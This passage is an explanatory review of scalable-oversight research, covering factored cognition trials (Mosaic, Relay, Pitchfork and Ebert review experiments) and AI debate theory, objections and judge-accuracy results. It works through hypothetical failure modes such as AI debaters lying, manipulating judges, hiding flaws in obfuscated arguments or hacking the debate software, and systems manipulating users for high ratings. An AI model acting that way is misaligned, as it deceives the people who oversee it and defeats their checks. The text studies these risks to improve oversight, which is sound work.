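# What factored cognition and debate experiments show about the difficulty of building oversight schemes

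## The two schemes and the difficulties foreseen before anyone tried them

Factored cognition and debate are two schemes for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Factored cognition splits a hard problem into small pieces and gives each piece to a worker who does not see the whole. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, who may know much less than they do. Researchers described both schemes in detail in 2018, when language models were still far too weak to take part. At the time, they and their critics also published long lists of what might go wrong. Those lists help show which of the difficulties in later experiments had been foreseen.

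### Why asking people directly stops working

A learning system needs some measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that measure can come from. A program can supply it for a game of Go, because the rules settle who won. A person can supply it for labelling photographs or driving, by demonstrating the task or scoring attempts. Neither can supply it for designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can't do the job or take in enough of it to tell good work from bad. Learning from outcomes is possible in principle but can be very slow, since an economic policy may take years to show its effects.

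When a goal is hard to measure, designers may be tempted to substitute something easier to measure. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of using user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes hard for satisfaction may end up maintaining false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives four reasons why even people's honest verdicts on answers may be wrong. People have biases. They lack expertise (a malpractice case may need both medicine and law). Some questions take more working out than a person can manage. And sometimes the right answer depends on how a particular community behaves, which an outsider may guess badly. A system that learns from such verdicts may have no standard of truth other than what people say is best, so it can produce wrong answers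 that sound right without any intent to deceive.

Both schemes rest on the hope that a person who cannot judge a whole problem can still judge a small part of it, if something else picks the right part.

### Factored cognition and amplification

In 2018, Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, set out a version of factored cognition in which each worker gets a workspace containing one question. The worker can answer it, write notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to a different person with a fresh workspace. Nobody works for more than about fifteen minutes. A decomposition is a split of one question into sub-questions whose answers combine to answer it.

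Suppose someone wants to compute 47 × 23. One worker receives 47 × 20 and returns 940, another receives 47 × 3 and returns 141, and whoever asked adds them to get 1,081. Neither worker needs to know the original problem. For larger material, workers pass pointers. For example, a question about why a character in a novel crashed the car includes a reference to the book, which later workers open a little at a time. Workers following this pattern can in principle carry out any algorithm. So when the scheme fails on a problem, it is because people with fifteen minutes each could not come up with the right algorithm between them, not because the scheme lacks computing power.

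A tree of people is also far too slow to be practical, since each extra level multiplies the number of workers. Amplification gets around this by training a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human H answering a question with access to a model M. Amplification trains M to imitate Amp(M), then repeats the process with the improved M helping H.

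In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the human receives a question, asks the main model a fixed number of sub-questions one at a time, reading each reply before asking the next, and then composes an answer. A second model learns from the transcripts to predict the human's moves, so the human doesn't have to work through every question. The two models together produce question-and-answer pairs, from which the main model learns to give the final answer in one step. At first the main model replies at random, so the human is effectively working alone. It soon learns to copy the answers the human can give unaided. The human can then use those answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too.

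Suppose a fixed rule moves each of 64 counters to a new square, and the question is where a given counter stands after eight moves. One way to split the question is to ask the model where the counter stands after four moves, then where a counter starting from that square would stand after four more. A model that can handle four moves can therefore produce training answers for eight. Once it has learned those, it can produce answers for sixteen.

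A task of this kind was one of five toy problems on which Christiano and his colleagues tested the method. The model learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, though with about twice the computation per question. But a hand-written program split the questions, and Christiano and his colleagues say the result does not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They also note that the trained model does not keep the decomposition. It approximates the output of an exponentially large team of copies of H, possibly by a quite different method, so sensible splits during training do not guarantee sensible reasoning inside the model.

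### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the second scheme, debate, for cases where a person cannot see the flaw in an answer. Developers can train a system to point out flaws, but the person may not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. Something then has to point out flaws in the criticism, and so on. Two systems can take turns doing this for as many rounds as necessary.

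In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the system can state its answer without running the debate.

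"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debaters never list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the month and the price of flights. All those points and counterpoints form a tree too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path down it. If both debaters are strong, their choice of path is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between two Go masters is evidence about the opening move.

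Debate depends on what Irving and his co-authors call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

Debate and factored cognition are closely related. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens a person splitting a task into manageable subtasks to a debate zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify. The two schemes differ in who chooses where to look. In amplification, a human or a model of one picks the sub-questions, and independent copies of the model answer them. In debate, an opponent picks the weak spot, and the agent defending an answer has to respond. This can save a lot of work. Finding the best of a thousand destinations by pairwise splitting takes about ten levels, like a knockout tournament, while a debate needs only two statements, one naming a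 destination and one naming a better destination if there is one. The drawback is that a player trying to win now chooses where to look.

### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving, Christiano and Amodei support the scheme with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions H can settle with help.

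With no help, the judge H can answer only questions it can compute in polynomial time, the class P. If one agent can supply evidence x for H to check, the class grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second agent can reply with y, the answer to question q is yes when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. This reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further round adds a level. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

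PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (again, polynomial in the length of the question), however long it takes. Counting primes is an example, because a program can check the numbers one at a time and store little more than its place and a running total, though this is impractically slow when the numbers are long.

Debate lets a judge settle a dispute about a count without doing the whole count. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also state how many there are up to 50. She correctly says 15, which commits her to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice must then say how her 11 primes divide between its two halves. After about seven halvings, they reach a single number, say 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge notices that 91 is 7 × 13 and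 rules for Bob, having done only some addition and one check. For numbers of n binary digits, the debate takes about n rounds, while the best known method of counting takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

Turn-limited Go and the simulation of a physical process over an exponential number of steps also fall within PSPACE. The class can be defined through adversarial games, which correspond to debate, or through recursion, which corresponds to amplification. "AI safety via debate" therefore expects the two schemes to have similar reach in theory. It calls all this an analogy, and does not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

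The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that neither side could have done better. No trained system plays that well, and the proof does not cover what almost-optimal debaters do.

It also requires debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example above, Bob beats Alice because he can work out which half contains the lie. If he can't, Alice can get away with it. This allows what researchers later named obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false conclusions whose error neither side can feasibly find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) partly addresses this problem with protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when restricted to strategies that fit a stated time limit.

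Debate also needs a reliable judge. The idealized judge, H, has little time but makes no mistakes, unlike real people, who make many. In 2018 the only quantitative test of debate used a small image classifier as the judge, so evidence about human judges had to come from other sources.

Such evidence needs a baseline, and the usual one is consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge decides whether to believe it. Experimenters commonly give the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every adviser would be right in half the cases. In the holiday example, consultancy would mean that Bob recommends Bali and nobody mentions the passport. The difference between judges' accuracy after a debate and after a consultancy measures what the opponent contributes. Testing whether either method beats the judge working alone requires a separate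 comparison.

### Objections to splitting, March to October 2018

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote up his objections to Christiano's amplification proposal in March 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Four of the objections are relevant to the experiments.

- Well-meaning parts do not add up to a well-meaning whole. If no worker sees what the whole is doing, the workers' good intentions have nothing to act on. Yudkowsky's name for such an arrangement is a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese text without understanding it.
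- Some ideas may not fit into a short working life. Take workers who last one day and can learn algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky doubts that any number of them, run in sequence, would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that rests on calculus and has no everyday metaphor.
- Imitation will be inexact. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person, but nobody knows how fast that assurance drains away as the copy gets worse.
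- A large, clever assembly that seeks its workers' approval will find ways to trick them into giving it.

Christiano agreed that agents with good aims can still together carry out a harmful optimisation, and that in that case "we're back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be broken up in the way he hoped, and proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them had different intuitions and running the tests.

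Ought had much the same question. In talks in April and May 2018 it asked whether factored cognition can recover what one person achieves by working over time, for essentially all important tasks, and whether large enough trees of short workspaces could then match or exceed any other systematic way of solving problems. It also named the problems most likely to break the scheme:

- puzzles that people solve by giving up, going to bed and seeing the answer next day in the shower;
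- exercises from halfway through a mathematics textbook, where the reader has built up concepts over weeks that a newcomer with fifteen minutes does not have;
- fact-checking, where people seem to adjust an overall impression by rules of thumb that they find hard to put into words.

Ought also worried that if a model automated some of the workers' steps, even a low rate of confident mistakes could cascade through a long sequence. In July 2018 Ought reported that it had run only informal experiments, with one person playing all the parts, and that it did not yet know how much harder decomposition becomes when the workers are isolated from one another.

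In the October paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues add the practical condition that the questions the model trains on must include every kind of sub-question the human will ask along the way. They leave it to the system's designer to arrange that, and they do not settle whether a model can learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

### Worries about debate, May 2018

*AI safety via debate* (2018) has a section of ten reasons to worry. In brief:

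- Judges may believe what they want to. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already holds, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.
- Judges may not follow. They may have to check inferences full of terms they have never met, or lose the thread of a hundred statements when they can hold only three in mind, and a debater could slip in a step with a hidden flaw.
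- Honesty may not win even before an unbiased judge. Many judgments combine several lines of evidence, a debate pursues one, and some sound reasoning uses concepts that the judge can't be brought to understand.
- Playing the game may cost ability that the system would otherwise spend on the answer, and human verdicts are slow to collect.
- Play close to the optimum may not be close to honest. Much depends on how far the judge rewards a better argument and how far an exposed flaw.
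- Training may go round in circles: both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then one of them lies and wins for a while.
- Debates may not settle. If each new statement still swings the judge at the end, the method is not working, and experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way.
- A strong system might manipulate the judge through text alone, or break into the software that runs the debate.
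- Random processes defeat the halving trick. Alice can pick the chance events so that every single step looks plausible and the outcome is wildly improbable.
- Training a system to convince people sounds like training it to deceive them. Rewarding both agents for seeming honest would be worse, since they could agree on the same lie.

The paper raises other difficulties outside that section, some of them more specific. If one debater is much stronger, it may lie in ways that the other cannot refute. Speaking first or second may be an advantage. A losing debater has reason to gamble, for example by making misleading statements, just as a Go player who is behind has reason to start a large fight. The rules let a debater win by refuting a single point, but a judge who has seen one of a debater's points refuted may still believe another that is more moving. Arguments that combine many weak pieces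 of evidence fit this rule badly, because each piece is weak by itself. The paper suggests that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

### Worries about judges, February 2019

Irving and Askell's paper focuses on the judge. They think of debate as an amplifier that makes a strong judge better, correcting some biases, but makes a weak judge worse, because the best strategy against a biased judge is to play to the bias. That suggests a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails, though Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and say it is unclear whether people are above the threshold. They leave seven questions open: how well people judge by default, whether one can tell good judges from bad, whether skill in one subject carries over to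 others, whether training helps, which kinds of question people answer best, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and whether teams do better than individuals.

They also predict problems with their planned experiments, in which people stand in for the AI debaters. People may be bad at lying, from lack of practice or inclination. If so, honesty would win for a reason that does not apply to a trained model. People can also give themselves away. In an informal game about a hidden photograph, a judge could identify the liar by having each side name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds. The questions also have to be hard enough that the judge does not know the answer, but the experimenters must know it.

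By then the experimenters had tried a few informal debates between experts. In one, about two classes of computational problem, a layperson who judged the whole exchange mistook the liar for the honest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question but said so little during the debate that the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout.

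### Foreseen, half foreseen, found in practice

A difficulty counts as foreseen if a text published before the experiment in which it occurred describes how the failure comes about, in enough detail for a reader to have recognised it when it happened. A general worry such as "humans may be poor judges" is not enough, because it covers nearly anything that could go wrong with a human judge.

A difficulty is "half foreseen" if only the general worry was already in print. This label also requires a dated text, along with some account of what the text leaves out. A difficulty is "found in practice" if neither the mechanism nor the worry had appeared in print. This label is the hardest to be sure of, because it depends on finding no earlier paper, and a single one would overturn it.

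A difficulty counts as foreseen if it was described before the first experiment in which it appeared. For factored cognition, the cutoff is late 2018. Ought's progress update of 31 December 2018 describes experiments with several users already running, though Ought calls them exploratory and does not offer them as substantial evidence for or against the scheme. Debate has no clear cutoff, because the 2019 paper mixes predictions with reports of earlier observations.

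The layperson who picked the liar had misread the question and had no good way of letting the debaters know. This difficulty counts as half foreseen because the 2018 debate paper warned that judges might not understand the debates, but only because of unfamiliar concepts or the length of the debates. It would have counted as foreseen if the judge had held on to a false belief from before the debate despite a sound rebuttal, since the paper anticipated that too.

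## Splitting a task among people who each see one piece

Ought began running factored cognition trials with several people in the autumn of 2018. By the end of the year, participants had spent about 100 hours on them, split evenly between two web apps. In Mosaic, people must work through a tree of questions and sub-questions. In Relay, they take turns at one shared document and organise the work however they like. In both, groups made slow progress on problems that one person could often have solved in an hour or so.

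### Mosaic

Mosaic follows the pattern Ought set out earlier in 2018, in which each workspace holds one question and each sub-question goes to someone else. Ought included two limits to stop anyone from doing the whole job in one workspace. A time budget gives each workspace a set number of seconds, which the participant can use or pass on to the sub-questions. A bandwidth limit caps the number of characters that can enter and leave.

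In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of them, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace. The groups needed at least one to two hours for a question that one person can answer in five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few of the questions they started. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

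Ought changed the set-up over time. It suspected that the 90-second limit made the problem harder than necessary because people rushed. Limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters in or out of a workspace, still forces people to split the question but gives them time to think. Ought also found that it needed a fairly stable group, whose members could get better at splitting questions and try out strategies together.

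To get through more of a tree in an hour, Ought added oracles, people with unlimited time and all the background information. An oracle directly answers the sub-questions that people could clearly have split further, so the other participants work on the ones where this is in doubt. This saves a lot of work, but a tree completed with an oracle's help is evidence for factored cognition only if people could have split the questions the oracle answered.

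Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably, but thought the trials had probably not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Where the time goes

In an invented example, a passage has five paragraphs, and the question is whether its author changed her mind about a dam. One person could read the passage and answer in about three minutes. In the tree, a new person takes each turn, and each turn lasts 90 seconds.

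1. Ann sees the question and a link to each paragraph. She asks what the author thinks of the dam in the first paragraph, and what she thinks in the last.
2. Ben opens the first paragraph and answers that the author is in favour, because of the floods.
3. Cara opens the last paragraph, which ends "I would sign it again." She doesn't know what the author signed, so she asks.
4. Dev opens the second paragraph, finds nothing, opens the third, and answers that it was a petition against the dam.
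5. Eve takes over Cara's workspace, reads the questions and Dev's answer, and concludes that the author ends up opposed.
6. Finn takes over Ann's workspace, reads both answers and replies that yes, the author changed her mind.

Six turns take nine minutes, three times as long as one reader needs. The participants open four paragraphs in total, which take perhaps two minutes to read. They spend the other seven minutes working out what someone else wanted and writing notes for the next person.

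Larger trees need more turns for splitting questions and combining answers, but this overhead is limited relative to the number of questions answered directly. Suppose that people always split a question in two, and that each split takes one turn to divide the question and another to combine the answers. A tree that ends in n questions answered directly contains n − 1 splits, so it takes n + 2(n − 1) = 3n − 2 turns. Eight such questions take 22 turns, or 33 minutes at 90 seconds a turn, of which 12 minutes are spent answering. On these assumptions, the total is always less than three times the work of answering alone. Ought's groups took at least six times as long as one person, even with several people working at once, so much of the delay must have come from within the turns or from turns that led nowhere.

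### Relay programming

Relay began as an idea for a game in which each player spends ten minutes on a hard programming problem and then emails whatever they like to the next player, who has never seen the problem. The inventor's example was a puzzle about cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes, which he thought he could probably solve alone in five hours. He suggested that players keep a list of jobs, such as investigating one approach and summarising how promising it looks.

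Ben Goldhaber built an app for Ought along these lines and ran games from September to November 2018. Players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematical insight and a working program. The site can check answers automatically. A simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

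In December 2018 Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and had spent about 47 hours taking 281 turns on 40 problems, four of which they had solved. Goldhaber and Owain Evans wrote up the experiment in July 2020 and gave slightly higher totals of 103 programmers and 48 hours, with the same four solutions.

The success rate of one problem in ten may partly reflect how little time the players had. The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes, and a single person might have needed that long. Of the 40 problems, 15 got fewer than five turns. Some of the failures were close. After 13 attempts at a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by 0.00000001. On another problem, Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

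Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone, and concluded only that it is probably less efficient than the usual way of working when the players are inexperienced. Ought also pointed out that some players could not have solved these problems by themselves, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to splitting the task.

### What slowed people down

Anyone who takes over a problem has to read the existing notes, which get longer every turn. One participant described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. This participant got furthest when a previous participant had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone can do in ten minutes without understanding the wider problem. Participants began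 to cross out old material and tag notes in square brackets to show their successors what to skip, and on one problem they spent several turns just tidying up.

Researchers foresaw that players would spend time catching up on earlier work. In the original proposal for the game, players condense earlier memos to help later players, and the expected slowdown is smallest for work that needs little context. Before anyone had played, another researcher predicted that the cubes puzzle would take more than 50 times as long by relay, because it is hard to explain things even to a copy of yourself.

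Long notes can still leave out what the next person needs. Ought found that new players tried to get as far as possible in their own ten minutes, though the group would have done better if they had spent some of that time preparing the next turn. Players usually needed several attempts to learn this. Restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for each part, and keeping a list of tasks that were ready to start all helped. Goldhaber later recommended deciding what each piece of work must produce before anyone begins it. But some jobs are hard to separate from their context. To find a bug, for instance, a player often has to understand both the problem and the code.

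A good hand-over can even be an advantage. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) reports that a new AI agent session given a thorough hand-over document did better than a long-running session with its full context, because it avoided revisiting dead ends. This is one practitioner's impression, without a controlled comparison to support it.

Ought partly foresaw that context would be lost in hand-overs. In July 2018 it asked how much isolation would add to the difficulty, but it did not suggest that players would neglect the next person in order to make progress themselves.

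Another difficulty is that the person who chooses the first split knows the least about the problem. In the dam example, Ann asked about the first and last paragraphs before she had read either. If the author had turned against the dam and then supported it again, Ben and Cara could both have answered correctly and the tree's final answer would still have been wrong. Relay players faced the same difficulty when a problem was so complicated that reading it took most of the first turn.

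Neither set of trials measured how often a bad first split left a problem unsolved, so there is less evidence for this obstacle than for the others. The game's inventor partly foresaw it. His proposal includes an instruction to abandon an approach that looks unpromising and return to the alternatives, so he evidently expected some wrong choices, but he did not explain how short turns would make them more likely.

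A mistake low in the tree is hard to catch higher up. If Dev had misread the petition as supporting the dam, Eve and Finn would have passed the mistake on, since neither of them opened the third paragraph. Something similar happened in Relay's longest chain, on a problem about numbers that contain all ten digits. The program kept a record of which digits it had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The line was still there when the last of 41 players finished, after nearly seven hours of combined work. The code had grown too long and complicated for players to find the bug easily in ten minutes.

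Ought noted that people who inherit work from strangers can't be confident that it is free of bugs. They can check it, but checking uses up the time that splitting the task was supposed to save. Ought had foreseen this problem when it warned about cascading mistakes. That warning concerned steps taken by a model, but people's mistakes spread in the same way.

Splitting a task also requires someone to decide which workspace gets the next free person, how much time to spend on each sub-question, and when to give up on it. In July 2018 Ought thought a human manager could assign the tasks. This was harder than expected, and Ought was in a good position to run trials with several people only after scheduling software took over. The software kept people out of each other's workspaces, spread the work evenly over the main questions, and had people finish sub-questions before returning to the questions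 above them.

None of those rules depends on which sub-question matters most. Participants also had not settled whether to use up spare time or give it back. Ought expected the question-answering system eventually to make such decisions itself, by treating "Which workspace should we show next?" as another question. Ought partly foresaw the need to reason about splitting, since it knew that someone would have to divide the work but underestimated how difficult that would be.

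### The dispute over what the trials show

Some critics thought the relay results confirmed what people already learn from working in companies. One critic, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, even though businesses would profit greatly from doing it well. For example, a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together will usually produce a worse one than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. The critic accepted that some problems split well, as production lines show. But a scheme for supervising AI has to split nearly every task it is used on, and one piece that nobody can split may ruin the result.

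The critic also passed on a relay player's story that the notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating each other's work, and eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. In this second-hand account, turns lasted about five minutes instead of ten, but the complaint about the notes fits what the other participant described.

A second critic, who had spent years in engineering teams, agreed that ten people can design something none of them could design alone. In this critic's experience, they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not do that, and the project would fail.

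Defenders of the scheme reply that nobody should have expected small groups to solve hard problems without automation or very large trees. One defender did not expect a few people to solve hard exercises from a textbook they hadn't read, and doubted that Ought had expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about growing the trees by having software repeat steps that people had already worked out.

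What Ought wrote at the time is evidence for this. In July 2018, before its first trials with several people, Ought planned to put off extensive experiments until its web app could reuse people's earlier steps. By December it had a separate prototype, Affable, that could do so in a very simple case. After a programmer worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, Affable could evaluate any such expression without help. But unlike reading comprehension, the lambda calculus has exact rules, and neither Mosaic nor Relay had any automation of this kind.

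The trials were also very small. Relay's players had ten minutes each, rather than the roughly fifteen Ought had envisaged, and the longest chain had only 41 turns. The researcher who predicted the 50-fold slowdown had estimated that the cubes puzzle would take about 1,500 turns.

Defenders add that a tree made from copies of one AI model would not behave like a company, because the copies would share the same aims and every copy could use a protocol that took great effort to work out. The first critic agreed about the protocol but doubted that shared aims would help much. Even when everyone means well, a wrong but persuasive message can spread up the tree because each reader finds it worth passing on. Bureaucracies also generally seem to get worse as they grow.

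The defenders have a good case that the trials do not refute factored cognition, but their argument makes the idea hard to test. If failure after seven turns, or 41, doesn't count against the idea, then no experiment that is practical to run with people may ever do so. One defender accepted that the scheme might work with AI systems even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people on a hard textbook exercise. Trials on this scale can still expose weak ways of splitting a problem and give some idea of the overhead that a larger tree would have to overcome.

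Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, has said his early examples of decomposition involved "a bit of a sleight of hand". They included rough numerical estimates, which break up into fairly obvious parts. To solve problems far beyond their own ability, people would in effect have to write general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which he thinks is harder to get right.

### From producing answers to evaluating them

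In March 2019, Ought switched from having people build answers out of pieces to having them judge finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls the first approach factored generation and the second factored evaluation. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might see two proposed answers and decide which was better. People can split that judgement into smaller questions, as they had split the original task.

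One reason for the change came from the trials. After a few experiments, Ought concluded that people needed extremely large trees to answer any task of interesting complexity. Oracles could replace most of a tree, but then someone had to choose which parts to leave for ordinary participants. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a part that people could not split successfully. Searching an answer for its weakest part in this way is already close to evaluating the answer.

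Ought's other reasons had less to do with the experiments. If an expert or a trained model can already give a good answer, people who can check it gain little by rebuilding it from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

Evaluation also gives a model more to learn from than demonstration does. A model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs some way to tell which of its imperfect attempts is better, and people can provide that by comparing answers. Stuhlmüller likened the change to a move from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score.

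Sudoku is an unusually favourable example, however, because a completed grid contains everything needed to check it. To check a claim about a long text, someone has to go back to the text. Evaluation also did not get rid of large trees. In one of the new experiments, participants worked on a single tree for more than two months without answering the main question.

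## Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought's first factored evaluation experiments were a game about album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. Ought asked a judge what a reviewer thought of an album, but let the judge read at most 650 characters, too few to take in the review. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other argued for a plausible wrong answer. They could argue as they liked, but they could not misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge had to choose between the experts' two replies, and this continued until a judge decided without asking anything.

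By late October 2019, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Even so, Ought could not show that judges reliably picked the honest answer. It had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only album reviews and the rules of this game. The trees of sub-questions also grew too large. One ran for over two months without an answer, although 22 people had worked through 195 assignments on its 42 sub-questions.

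One suggested strategy was to have the experts start by writing a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, and then to check the arguments. Ought's next experiment was similar. Ought's staff built small arguments in advance, and the participants only had to check them.

### Claims about film reviews

Ought (2020) reported this experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The texts were randomly chosen film reviews by Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and that verdict served as the right answer. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations to undermine each step.

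Each argument came in three versions. Depth 0 included only the claim. Depth 1 added quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations.

A participant judged one step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. For a step that rested on quotations, the judge read up to 200 characters on each side and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. For the top step of a depth-2 argument, the judge had to assume that the subclaims were true and estimate how likely that made the main claim. In debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

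At least four people judged each step, and Ought merged their estimates by taking a percentile. A low percentile favours the more doubtful judges. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if the merged estimate was above a chosen threshold, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

The experts wrote 51 arguments, and 49 of them received enough judgments at every step for the main analysis. Of these, 24 were for true claims and 25 were for false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments in all. The depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average.

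### What the judges caught

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. When they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims, so the wording did not give the answer away. Judges who saw evidence did better:

| | Claim alone | Quotations (depth 1) | Subclaims and quotations (depth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
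| All claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each column it picked the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2, these settings rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The first column gives some idea of how much this helps, since judges with no evidence still score 55% with no false claims accepted. The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, because the difference is small and judges of the top step at depth 2 could read somewhat more text.

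The weakest step of each depth-2 argument provides better evidence. When Ought merged the judgments at the 25th percentile, nine of the arguments for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, but only one of the arguments for true claims did. So in about a third of the false cases, people who had never seen the review found a step implausible.

### Disagreement over single steps

Judges who read the same few hundred characters gave widely different estimates of how likely a claim was to be true, although Ought had expected that using several judges per step would smooth out occasional mistakes. The judges also tended to believe claims. Their average estimate was above 50% on most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. They all accepted some of the true claims, but there was no false claim that they all rejected.

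Because the estimates disagreed so much, the results depended heavily on how they were merged. When the method used the 1st percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 29%, 90% of the claims it accepted were true and it classified 67% of the arguments correctly. With the median and a threshold of 75%, those figures fell to 60% and 55%. Few combinations of settings did well on both measures.

The best settings at depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judges on a step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate. An average depth-2 argument received about 32 judgments, and a single very sceptical one could be enough to reject it. Under this rule, adding judges makes a sound argument more likely to fail.

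Mistakes on single steps also compound. If judges got each step right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get all five steps of an argument right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Because every step has to pass, the method would reject about 41% of sound five-step arguments.

These errors rarely let an unsound argument through. If one of the five steps is bad, the argument passes only when judges wrongly pass that step and also pass the other four, which happens about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴). So under this rule, errors on steps mostly lead judges to reject true claims, as happened in the experiment. Judges there accepted 10 of 24 true claims, which averaged 4.2 steps each. If the steps are independent, that corresponds to sound steps passing about 81% of the time.

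Voting helps if the judges are good. If five judges each get a step right 90% of the time, independently, their majority is right 99% of the time, and all five steps come out right 96% of the time. If each judge is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and all five steps come out right only 15% of the time. If most judges would make the same mistake about a step, voting makes that mistake more likely.

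Researchers working on amplification had described the compounding of errors by October 2016 and had proposed voting among several agents as a remedy. The disagreement over single steps was only partly foreseen. In February 2019, a month before the factored evaluation experiments began, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warned that people may differ greatly in how well they answer questions, and that some disagreements will persist regardless. This general warning about human judgement did not explain why people would disagree about a step that fits in a few lines, even though steps were made small so that they would be easy to judge.

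### What a step loses without its context

Ought reviewed the method's mistakes at one intermediate setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, to find their causes. At that setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

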